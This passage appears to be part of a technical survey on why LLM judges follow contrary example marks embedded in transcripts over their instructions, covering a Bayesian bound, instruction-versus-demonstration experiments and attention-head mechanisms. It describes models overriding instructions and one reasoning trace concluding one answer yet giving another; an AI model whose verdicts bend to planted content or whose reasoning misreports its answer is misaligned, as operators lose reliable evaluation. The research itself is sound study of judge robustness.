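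The two approaches behave so differently because one teacher made all the marks for one purpose, so the source is a single fact about the whole transcript. If a reviewer's employer has asked her to check the arithmetic, each page of marks for politeness makes her surer that the marks were made for someone else's purposes, not that her employer wants politeness. A judge that decided the source separately for each mark would lose this protection, because the ceiling would multiply with every mark. At ρ = 0.5, it would be 2 after one mark and 64 after six, already enough to overcome b = −4.

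The ceiling also depends on the range of content the judge allows for. If it treats politeness as one of ten equally likely rules that an unrelated marker might follow, the "only content" reading predicts the marks a tenth as well, and override becomes possible once ρ exceeds about 0.84. The judge is more vulnerable to override if it assumes unrelated marks are haphazard, because every orderly mark then counts against that reading and the ceiling rises with the length of the transcript.

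An override under a clear instruction therefore suggests a fault in how the judge handles the source. The judge may not represent the source, which amounts to fixing ρ at 1, or it may apply only a discount. It may represent the source but set ρ too high, perhaps because the marks look like the examples that operators put into prompts. Or it may model poorly what unrelated marks look like. The main alternative explanation is a weak instruction, because with b = −1 the threshold for ρ drops to 0.63, as in the case of the school that asked only whether a reply was "good".

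The bound describes what a sound reasoner would do with the marks, so a judge that exceeds it is making a mistake, whether or not it is Bayesian. The value of ρ should not always be low. For a marking guide that the operator has told the judge to grade by, it should be close to 1.

The table also suggests an experiment that keeps the instruction and the last reply fixed while lengthening the transcript from a few marked replies to several hundred. A judge that only discounts embedded examples will follow the instruction at first but eventually follow the examples, whereas one that treats their source as a single open question will shift a little toward the examples and then level off. Short transcripts are not enough to distinguish the two, since at 16 examples a discount of one half and a ρ of 0.9 give almost the same result, 0.12 and 0.14.

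## Experiments in which instructions and examples disagree

The crossover formula predicts that enough contrary examples will outweigh any instruction, but the curves that support it came from prompts in which no instruction opposed the examples. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested 13 models, all released before May 2026, on conversations in which the user asks for one kind of answer and the assistant's earlier turns show another.

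### Up to fifty contrary answers

Each trial opens with a short system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, followed by a user message with an instruction and a first factual question. In the simplest version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers write the assistant's first N answers themselves, all of them "EU". The model then answers a new question on its own, and "USA" counts as following the instruction. The researchers test twelve values of N from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions at each, for a total of 420 trials for every model and instruction.

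Five of the 13 main instructions asked for a fixed phrase in this way. The other eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian after scripted answers in French, or writing JavaScript after examples in Python. A follow-up added three more instructions, for a total of 16. On average, the models followed the instruction in 27 per cent of trials with fixed phrases and 43 per cent of those with tasks. For fixed phrases, the averages for individual models ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3 235B to 99 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

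Half of the values of N are 8 or lower, so these averages depend heavily on short conversations. The point at which a model first fell to 50 per cent is more informative. For fixed phrases, nine of the 13 models had fallen to 50 per cent by the third scripted answer, according to the table of per-model results, but the paper's text conflicts with this and puts six models still above 50 per cent. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 without reasoning, fell to that level after a single answer. On tasks, GPT-5.2 did not fall to 50 per cent until the 43rd answer.

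Llama 3.3 was the exception, still following fixed-phrase instructions 95 per cent of the time after 50 contrary answers. Camassa and Shiller suggest that Meta may have stressed obedience to system prompts in training, or that the chat template or training data may be responsible. The first explanation doesn't quite fit, because their instruction was in a user message. On tasks, Llama 3.3 fell to 50 per cent at 22 scripted answers, as did Claude Opus 4.6, and it averaged 70 per cent to Opus's 67. Its resistance to contrary examples therefore seems mainly limited to short fixed phrases. Llama 3.1 also did worse on tasks than on fixed phrases, while the other eleven models did better. Without the two Llamas, the averages are 15 per cent for fixed phrases and 39 per cent for tasks, a larger difference than in the overall figures.

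General ability explains little of the variation. The researchers compared their results with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on IFBench, which measures how well models follow precise instructions. Neither score correlated significantly with performance on fixed phrases. On tasks, the correlation was 0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench, and the second just missed significance (p = 0.052). With only 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, an operator can't assume that a bigger model will resist the examples better. Gemma-3 12B followed fixed-phrase instructions 26 per cent of the time, while the larger Gemma-3 27B did so only 8 per cent of the time.

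### Why a one-word verdict may be fragile

Unlike the tasks, the fixed phrases never vary, and a model can repeat one, such as "USA", without reading the question. How far the result applies to judges depends on which of these differences made the models so easy to sway, because a judge has to read what it assesses but usually returns a short label.

Camassa and Shiller ran a follow-up on three models to separate the effect of having to read the question from the effect of variety in the answers. In the version that required reading but had no variety, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" and answer with that word alone, after scripted answers that were always "economics". In the version with variety, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about animals after scripted passages about geography, or the reverse.

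| What the instruction asked for | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| A one-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Sentences about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Tasks from the main experiment | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, classifying a question was nearly as fragile as repeating a phrase. GPT-5.2 fell to 50 per cent after two scripted labels and Gemma after three, although the label, "economics", was wrong for every question and was not a permitted answer. Free-text answers held up much better, even when they had nothing to do with the question. Camassa and Shiller think that identical one-word answers make the pattern as clear as possible, and that attention heads which copy earlier text can then reproduce it.

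This is the part of their study most similar to judging, and it suggests that yes-or-no verdicts are the outputs most vulnerable to contrary examples. But the evidence comes from only three models, and Llama 3.3 shows the opposite order, performing best on the shortest answers.

The scripted labels also differ from the teacher's marks in that they were all "economics", so a model could match the pattern by copying the last answer. The marks in the tutor's transcript are half "yes" and half "no", so a judge that copied the last one would be following neither politeness nor correctness. To adopt the politeness rule, it has to connect the marks with the replies. The classification result therefore applies most directly to a transcript in which every reply has the same mark, and it may overstate the danger from a balanced one. A closer test would keep the labels "science" and "humanities" but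 have the scripted answers assign them by another rule, such as question length.

The follow-up also does not show that a judge would be safer if it wrote a paragraph before its verdict. In the free-text versions, the scripted answers were as varied as the answer the model had to write, whereas a judge that explains itself first would still read one-word marks in the transcript and give a one-word verdict.

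### Prior beliefs and training

Models followed instructions more often when the instructions agreed with what developers train models to say. When the user asked for "I love being helpful" and the scripted answers were "I hate being helpful", models followed the instruction 32 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the two phrases were swapped. Models followed an instruction to answer that the earth is round in 33 per cent of trials, and an instruction to answer that it is flat in 23 per cent.

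Most of this effect comes from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the agreeable instructions 87 per cent of the time and the disagreeable ones 6 per cent. It averaged 49 per cent over all five fixed phrases, which implies about 60 per cent on "USA" against "EU", where its training gives it no reason to prefer either. Llama 3.3 and Gemma-3 27B showed almost no gap between the two kinds of instruction, because one nearly always followed the instruction and the other hardly ever did.

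Exchanging the phrases changes the instruction and the example at once, so the design can't show whether a model is more likely to follow an instruction it favours or less likely to copy an example it disfavours. In the crossover formula, the two have the same effect, because a prior belief shifts the starting odds, b, whichever side it favours. The polite tutor's judge is helped somewhat by such a belief, because it learned in training that one third plus one third is two thirds, which agrees with its instruction. A judge that applies an unusual house rule has no such help. The effect was erratic, however, on tasks where models had to work a liking or a dislike for being helpful into their answers. The gap averaged only 4 points, and ranged from 48 points in the expected direction for GPT-5.2 to 51 points in the opposite direction for Kimi K2.

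Later training also shifts the starting odds. Camassa and Shiller tested the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 32B model at three of its published stages of training. After fine-tuning on sample responses, the model followed its instructions 4 per cent of the time, both for fixed phrases and for tasks. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, raised this to 11 per cent for fixed phrases and 22 per cent for tasks. A last stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did not raise either figure further.

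Preference training helped most at the start. After one contrary answer, it raised instruction-following from 43 to 85 per cent for fixed phrases and from 30 to 94 per cent for tasks. By the 16th contrary answer, instruction-following on fixed phrases had fallen to zero in all three versions. A change in b alone would have much the same effect, delaying the crossover without changing the endpoint. Meta's extra instruction tuning between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 had a larger effect. After 50 contrary answers, Llama 3.1 followed fixed-phrase instructions 49 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 followed them 95 per cent of the time.

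### What reasoning changes

Camassa and Shiller also tested two of the models with reasoning switched on, so that they worked through the problem in text before answering, and both did much better. In the table comparing the settings, GPT-5.2 rose from 17 to 64 per cent on fixed phrases and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks. (The table of all 13 models gives 10 per cent, not 17, for GPT-5.2 on fixed phrases without reasoning. The paper does not explain the difference, which is small compared with the gain.) Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, rose from 2 to 68 per cent on fixed phrases and from 4 to 60 per cent on tasks. Its score still fell to 50 per cent at 31 contrary answers for fixed phrases and 22 for tasks.

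Three published examples of Hermes's reasoning show how it could still go wrong. After 43 French translations, it recognized that the user had asked for Russian but, after going back and forth, concluded that the instruction must have been a mistake and that the user wanted French. This is the inference from the previous section written out, and a person reading the same conversation might reach the same conclusion. In a second example, Hermes was instructed to say that it hated being helpful. It interpreted the eight earlier cheerful answers as a sign that its programming avoided negative statements, and gave another cheerful answer.

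In the third example, Hermes identified the earlier answers as errors and concluded that every answer from then on should be "USA", but then answered "EU". An operator who checked only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. These are three selected cases from one model, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

A model's prediction of whether it will follow an instruction can't replace a test. When Camassa and Shiller asked models for such predictions, 83.5 per cent were correct, but mostly because models that usually failed to follow the instruction also predicted that they would fail. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14 per cent of trials but followed it in 93 per cent. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following fixed-phrase instructions fell from 41 to 14 per cent when it was asked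 for a prediction, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10 to 33 per cent.

### One sentence against a definition

In the word experiment by Goworek and Dubossarsky, a single sentence could reverse the instruction. When told to read "letter" as "mouse", Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tends to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". If the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" comes between the instruction and the text to complete, the model goes back to "mouse". That sentence only uses "mouse" in its normal sense, so it agrees with what the model would have assumed without the instruction.

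The other reversal is more like a demonstration. The instruction is to read "mouse" as "letter", and the sentence, "The letter eats crumbs", uses "letter" where "mouse" belongs. The model's preference moved from "mouse" to "letter", much as it did under the opposite instruction. Without the instruction, the same sentence if anything made "mouse" more likely, by about 5 points.

One explanation is that a single odd sentence is too little evidence that two words have been swapped. An instruction that links the words makes a swap plausible, and one sentence can then settle its direction. Goworek and Dubossarsky do not claim to know the mechanism, but they checked that the instruction's wording was not responsible. Four other versions gave the same pattern on 56 word pairs, including one that said the redefinition held for the rest of the conversation.

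The 870 pairs reuse 30 words, so they are not 870 independent tests. The instruction also told the model how to interpret a word, while the experiment measured which word it would write. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" does not strictly require the model to write "letter" when referring to a mouse.

For judges, the result matters most when an operator gives a common word a special meaning. If the school tells its judge that "correct" means "right, with the working shown", any reply in the transcript that calls an answer without working correct uses the word in its usual sense and could weaken the definition, as "The mouse eats crumbs" did. The instruction in the tutor example is safer in this respect because it relies on the ordinary meaning of "factually correct". No one has run this comparison on a judge, and Qwen2.5 answered without reasoning in this experiment.

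### The place and the source of the examples

Neither experiment measures how often content that a model is asked to inspect overrides its instructions. Camassa and Shiller put their examples in the assistant's own turns, and Goworek and Dubossarsky did not mark their sentence as data. By contrast, a teacher's marks are in a document that the operator gave the judge to assess.

Examples in the assistant's turns probably have more influence than examples in a file. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents navigating a maze after seeing a sample of earlier moves. When the sample went right, left, right, left, the agents explored badly under every method the researchers tried. The researchers conclude that models treat their own past actions as examples to imitate, whatever their quality. "EU" in an assistant turn is the model's own earlier answer in the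 same conversation, whereas a mark in a file is someone else's. The rates of 27 and 43 per cent may therefore be too pessimistic for judges, but nobody has measured by how much.

Telling the model where the answers came from seems to help. In a smaller test on the "USA" instruction, Camassa and Shiller had the user explain that the assistant's answers would be fixed in advance for a while and that the model should follow the instruction after that. Five of six models improved, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14 to 54 per cent and Gemma-3 27B from 8 to 35 per cent. In the previous section's terms, the explanation should lower ρ, the probability that the examples are relevant to the model's own task.

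But Llama 3.3 fell from 100 to 52 per cent, which left the average gain at 8 points, with a confidence interval from −25 to 41. The researchers attribute the drop to noise, since there were only 15 trials at each length, but noise seems unlikely to explain a 48-point drop across all lengths combined. Unlike the plain instruction, the explanation also named the competing answer, which may have made "EU" more prominent.

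A direct test of whether the source of examples matters would take examples that contradict the instruction and place them first among the operator's instructions, then inside a document marked as data. Two studies each do part of this. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five examples between the system prompt and the user message on ten open models. Position alone changed up to 45.5 per cent of answers for a small Qwen model that sorted news stories by topic. Larger models' answers usually changed less. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20 per cent of answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but less than 10 per cent from the 70-billion version. All the examples were helpful and agreed with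 the task, so the study shows that position matters but not whether models discount examples from an untrusted source.

The second study tested conflicting instructions without examples. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (October 2026) gave 14 open models up to five instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as five different ways of capitalising the names in a file. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its order, the role of the message containing it, and the label identifying its source. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the answers that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23 to 63 per cent did.

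The system message gave less protection than its rank would suggest. On tasks about which tool to use or where to save a file, models followed the operator's policy less often when Laddha and colleagues sent it first as a real system or developer message than when they sent the same words first as labelled text from the user. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off. Models also rarely pointed out a conflict between two instructions. When they chose one, at most 3 per cent of their answers mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, by the researchers' keyword count.

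These figures do not carry over directly to the teacher's marks, which contain no instruction. They do show that putting the judge's instruction in the system message does not guarantee that these models will follow it. They also mean that an experiment on examples has to vary role and position separately. If the examples moved from the system message to a later document, a change in the verdict could come from the role, the distance to the question, or the break between messages.

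### Results from late 2026

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which measures how many examples a written description is worth. It was run in October and November on models that included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. In the main task, the model sees a few numbers and must guess the next one. One added sentence describes the average that the numbers should have. The sentence is worth the number of extra examples the model would need to make equally small errors without it.

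An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the most precise description as much weight as about 35 examples. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol gave it the weight of 10 examples and Claude Opus 4.6 the weight of about 6. With reasoning, both models reached 35. The models without reasoning relied too little on what the prompt stated and too much on the examples, an error in the same direction as the one Camassa and Shiller found. Even with reasoning, when the description gave the average only as one number "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 often repeated the first number and largely ignored the examples.

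A second task is closer to judging. The model sorts messages into two folders by a company policy, one of 60 possible rules about things such as whether a message requests a payment. It sees a note about the policy and a few messages already sorted. In one version, the prompt says that the note has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. A good reasoner should then trust the note less when the sorted messages contradict it and more when they agree with it. Nguyen and colleagues compared each prediction with this ideal and with a cruder method that keeps trust in the note at 50 per cent unless the sorted messages rule it out. With four sorted messages, Haiku 5.5 was closer to the ideal in 99 per cent of the cases that could distinguish the two methods, and GPT-6 Sol with a little reasoning was closer in 87 per cent. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol was closer in only 45 per cent, even though it could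 identify the individual properties of the messages almost perfectly.

In this setup the examples are always genuine and the instruction may be wrong, so a model is right to follow the examples when the two conflict. An LLM judge, however, should keep to its instruction, and the examples it sees may belong to someone else's task. The same skill would help a judge only if it correctly assumed where the scores in the examples came from.

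One result from the number task suggests how an operator might supply that assumption. When the prompt warned that the description had a 50 per cent chance of being wrong but did not say what would be true in that case, GPT-6 Sol trusted the description almost equally whatever the examples showed. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 adjusted only a little. Without a stated alternative, the prompt has no single right answer, so the models were not simply failing. Once the prompt stated the alternative, all three adjusted almost exactly as much as the ideal reasoner. Similarly, a judge may make little use of a warning that the transcript contains marks "for other purposes", but more use of one saying that a teacher marked the replies for politeness. Nguyen and colleagues tested warnings only about descriptions, not about examples, and an operator often won't know what a stranger's marks were for.

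## How examples are turned into a task inside the network

Each layer of a language model applies the attention formula several times in parallel, with different learned weights each time. Each of these parallel units is an attention head. At the token where the model is about to write, a head computes

output = Σ_j α_j · W v_j,

where α_j is the share of attention on token j, v_j is that token's value vector and W is a learned matrix. The head adds its output to the vector that the network holds for the current token. Only attention heads move information from one token to another. If the teacher's marks change the verdict, some heads must therefore carry something from the marks to the place where the judge writes "yes" or "no".

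Researchers studying ordinary prompts with examples have found two kinds of attention head that turn the examples into a task. Induction heads copy an earlier label, and function-vector heads carry a summary of the task.

### Copying an earlier label

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. If token B followed token A the first time, then when A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B (prefix matching) and makes B more probable as the next token (copying).

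This takes two heads in different layers. The network must find B by the token that came before it, but B's vector at first contains information only about B. A head in an earlier layer therefore copies information about each token into the next token's vector, so B's vector also records that A preceded it. When A appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to find and copy B.

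Suppose the word "Mark:" comes before each of the teacher's eight marks and again after the last reply. At the final "Mark:", a strict induction head would attend to all eight earlier marks and raise "yes" and "no" about equally, because there are four of each. Exact copying therefore can't produce the politeness rule. Olsson and colleagues argue, however, that the same heads also complete patterns approximately, by matching a token to an earlier one that resembles it. Such a head might match the tutor's warm congratulation to earlier warm replies and copy their "yes". The verdict would then follow politeness even if the network didn't represent politeness as a rule. But the head might equally match replies by topic and copy the mark from another question about fractions.

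A judge also normally writes its verdict in its own turn, after a role tag, rather than beside the last reply. No mark in the transcript follows such a tag, so there are few exact matches to copy from. Copying fits Camassa and Shiller's conversations better, because every earlier assistant turn in them began with the same tag and continued with "EU".

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a task from examples.

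### A vector that stands for the task

In 2023 two groups independently found that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the demonstrated task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located it with a causal experiment:

1. They ran the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
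2. They shuffled the labels in the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the task and the right answer became less probable.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They averaged this rise over prompts and tasks, and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
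5. They added together the average outputs of these heads for a task. The sum is the task's function vector.

The third step makes the experiment a causal test, because only one head's output differs between the two runs. Like the shuffled marks in the tutor's test, the shuffled prompts keep the labels but remove the rule.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the network's state about a third of the way through its layers. On six tasks, accuracy without any examples rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2 per cent of the time with it. A function vector can therefore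 set the task even when the text is laid out differently from the examples, which matters for a judge whose verdict looks nothing like the transcript.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the network's whole state at one token instead of the output of selected heads. Their prompts listed pairs joined by arrows and ended with an input and an arrow. They used a dummy for this last input so that the state at the final arrow could not depend on the real question. They then copied that state from a middle layer into a prompt that had the real question but no examples. The model kept about 80 to 90 per cent of its normal accuracy. With neither the examples nor the copied state, it reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

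In another experiment, the prompt demonstrated task A, but the researchers inserted the vector for task B in the middle of the computation.

| Task A, in the examples | Task B, in the inserted vector | Accuracy on A, nothing inserted | Accuracy on B, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | Same letter in upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
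| Past tense of a verb | "-ing" form of a verb | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When Hendel and colleagues overwrote the model's state with a vector for task B, the model mostly performed task B, even though the later layers could still attend to the examples of task A. If a vector for politeness has formed where a judge writes its verdict, the later layers may likewise apply it even though the instruction to check correctness is still in the prompt. The experiment supports this inference only in part. It shows how strong a task vector is once it is in place, but overwriting the state removed whatever the network had gathered there about task A, whereas a judge has to form a vector from an instruction and marks that disagree.

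### Which heads matter

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2 per cent on each score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they shared 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still correlated, and the leading function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

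This correlation had confounded earlier experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples fell. When they removed only induction heads that were not also function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when heads were removed at random. Removing only function-vector heads that were not also induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two sets of results therefore conflict much less than they appear to.

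Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads lost their induction behaviour as they gained function-vector behaviour, but none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

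The politeness rule requires more than copying a word, and the models' ability to learn such rules depends mostly on function-vector heads, so these heads are the more likely route for the marks in the tutor's judge. However, the largest model in the comparison was Llama 2 7B, from 2023.

### Adding up the examples

A function vector has to combine several examples into one. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, which the network forms as a weighted sum of the real ones. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention. If the columns of X are the example inputs, the columns of Y their outputs and β the weights, a single layer using the combined example estimates the task as

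W = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ.

This matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one and responds to only a single direction in the input. Dong and colleagues proved that no such matrix can turn x into y and also y into x, unless x and y are identical or exact opposites. They then tested this on Llama-7B. With ten examples in the prompt, the model changed lower case to upper case, and upper to lower, with an accuracy of 1.00. With a task vector, the accuracies were 0.91 and 0.99. When the task was to switch each letter to the other case, accuracy was still 1.00 with the examples but only 0.55 with the vector.

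The politeness rule stays within this limit because it turns one property of a reply into one of two labels, which a matrix of rank one can do. The weights still matter, because if "polite" and "curt" are opposites, and "yes" and "no" are too, equal weights on four polite and four curt replies would cancel out in this linear picture. The letter-case test also shows that examples can affect the answer by routes other than a single vector, so a repair that removed the vector might leave some of their influence. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture may not fully describe in-context learning.

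Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the sum directly, mainly in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to one example and the question, and recorded the resulting function vector, v_i. They then fitted the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum, Σ w_i v_i. The fitted and original vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (identical directions would give 1), and inserting the fitted vector reproduced most of the original's effect.

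The weights depend on how clearly an example identifies the task. Wang and colleagues mixed examples that fit only one task with examples that fit several. For instance, "put" paired with "put" fits both "past tense" and "copy the word". In one test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the researchers prevented the examples from exchanging information, the function-vector heads gave those three 32 per cent of their attention, close to the equal share of 30 per cent. When each example could draw on the ones before it, the three received 61 per cent. Swapping the key vectors of ambiguous and unambiguous examples removed the preference, so the keys help to cause it.

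If the same mechanism operates in the tutor's transcript, the marks on the four replies where politeness and correctness conflict should have the most influence on the vector, as we would also expect from the Bayesian account. The mechanism may also explain why each further example has less effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that additional examples are partly redundant once a strong task direction has formed.

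Together these results give a likely path from the marks to the verdict:

1. In the early layers, each mark takes in information about the reply beside it, because a bare "yes" says nothing about politeness. Dong and colleagues saw labels draw on their own inputs in this way.
2. The marked replies exchange information, which makes the revealing ones more prominent.
3. In the middle layers, function-vector heads at the verdict position attend to the marks and add up what they find. Todd and colleagues found that these heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples.
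4. The later layers apply the result to the last reply, and "yes" becomes more probable than "no".

Experiments support each step for prompts that present the examples as the task. We are inferring that the same steps occur when the examples are embedded in a document the model is asked to judge.

### Instructions take a partly different route

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They adapted Todd and colleagues' procedure by replacing the shuffled examples with text that gives no information about the task. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on questions given without instructions or examples from below 20 per cent to above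 50 per cent.

Instructions and demonstrations mostly worked through different attention heads. Of the 20 most influential heads for each, only 7 were shared in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The influence of demonstrations was more concentrated in a few heads with large effects, while instructions worked through many heads with small effects. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, although in some models adding the same vector twice worked just as well.

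Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors from the heads they found with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and the activations they recorded with the other. Instruction heads with demonstration activations generally worked better than demonstration heads with instruction activations. So the heads that matter for instructions also play some part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

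Each of their prompts contained either an instruction or demonstrations, never both. Any conclusion about what happens when the two conflict is therefore an inference, but it bears on how to repair a judge.

An instruction and a set of marks can both contribute to the network's state at the verdict position, the instruction through many weak heads and the marks through a few strong ones. The stronger influence probably doesn't erase the weaker one. The crossover formula likewise adds their effects. The concentration of the marks' effect in a few strong heads does not prove that demonstrations are stronger than instructions, because Davidson and colleagues measured the two kinds of head against different baselines.

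Switching off the demonstration heads would also be an imperfect fix. Some information from the examples would still pass through the instruction heads, and the judge could no longer use a marking guide its operator had supplied.

Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Davidson and colleagues compared four training stages of OLMo 2 7B. Vectors from demonstrations already worked in the pretrained model, while those from instructions improved with fine-tuning on sample responses and again with preference training. A final stage of reinforcement learning added little, as in Camassa and Shiller's tests on a later OLMo model. Davidson and colleagues also found no sign that later training had altered the demonstration heads, which is consistent with such training changing b in the crossover formula but not γ.

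### When the examples disagree

In March 2026, Jiao, Wang and Hu traced a conflict between examples through the layers of four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families (*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*). In one task, the model had to work out an unknown arithmetic operation from examples and apply it. In the other, it learned invented words for real things. They created the conflict by changing one example so that it followed a different rule.

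One contrary example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven out of eight examples were correct, although a reasoner who counted the evidence would hardly change its answers at that ratio. In the arithmetic task, when Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the contrary example's rule 81 per cent of the time. The size of the drop also depended on the contrary example's position, even though the examples were equally informative.

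To find where each rule first appears, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the rule from the network's state at each layer. With one contrary example present, the probes detected both rules, most clearly in the early-to-middle layers. The researchers also decoded the state at each layer as if it were the last, a method called the logit lens. This showed almost no confidence in either rule until the late layers, where both rose together. In the published example, the correct rule ended with a probability of 0.39 and the contrary one with 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero when all the examples agreed. (For this measurement, they asked the model to name the rule instead of applying it.)

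They then looked for the heads responsible. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to one position, and their output changes sharply when the example there changes. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, lose much of their preference for the correct rule when a contrary example appears. Removing eight vulnerability heads improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy under conflict by a relative 11.1 per cent, and removing five susceptible heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's by 10.3 per cent. Removing random heads lowered accuracy. But the gains stayed below 2 per cent in Qwen3-4B and below 5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, so the identified heads explain only a small part of the fault in the larger models.

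Jiao and colleagues did not test a case like this one, where the teacher's marks all agree with one another and conflict only with the instruction. If a judge handles it like the cases they did test, both rules will be present in its middle layers and its late layers will determine the outcome. Finding politeness in the middle layers would then be a warning sign, but not evidence of an override, because a judge that goes on to answer correctly might show it too.

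The examples in Han-yu Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (June 2026) are closer in form to the tutor's marks. Wang gave small Pythia models four examples labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as A if two numbers add up to more than seven. Some of the attention heads that responded to the labels supported the answer the rule required, and others worked against it. The supporting heads put 34 to 52 per cent of their attention on the example labels. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six settings. In one setting, however, accuracy rose only from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent on a two-way choice, so these models had barely learned the task.

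On one of the tasks, removing either group of heads from the smallest model changed the log odds of the right answer by more than 0.2, in opposite directions, but removing both groups changed them very little. So if an experimenter switches off every head in a judge that responds to the teacher's marks and the verdict stays the same, those heads may still have been involved.

### What researchers have traced in judges

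In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (May 2026), Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues write that nobody had causally investigated the mechanism of judgment in LLM judges before. They tested five open models on five kinds of judgment, including grammar, sentiment and preference between answers. For each combination of model and judgment, they compared prompts that deserved opposite ratings and estimated how much every connection in the network contributed to the difference. In 21 of the 25 combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

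Much of this circuitry was shared across tasks and output formats, and lay in the middle-to-late layers. Separate branches after it turned the assessment into a number or a word, and could distort it. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

If this division holds generally, the teacher's marks could change what the shared part assesses, from correctness to politeness, or they could leave that assessment intact and change only the output word. In the second case, the judge's activations would still encode that two sixths is wrong, and an operator might be able to recover that information. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) cites work in which probes extracted a model's preferences more accurately than its written judgments did, across four model families.

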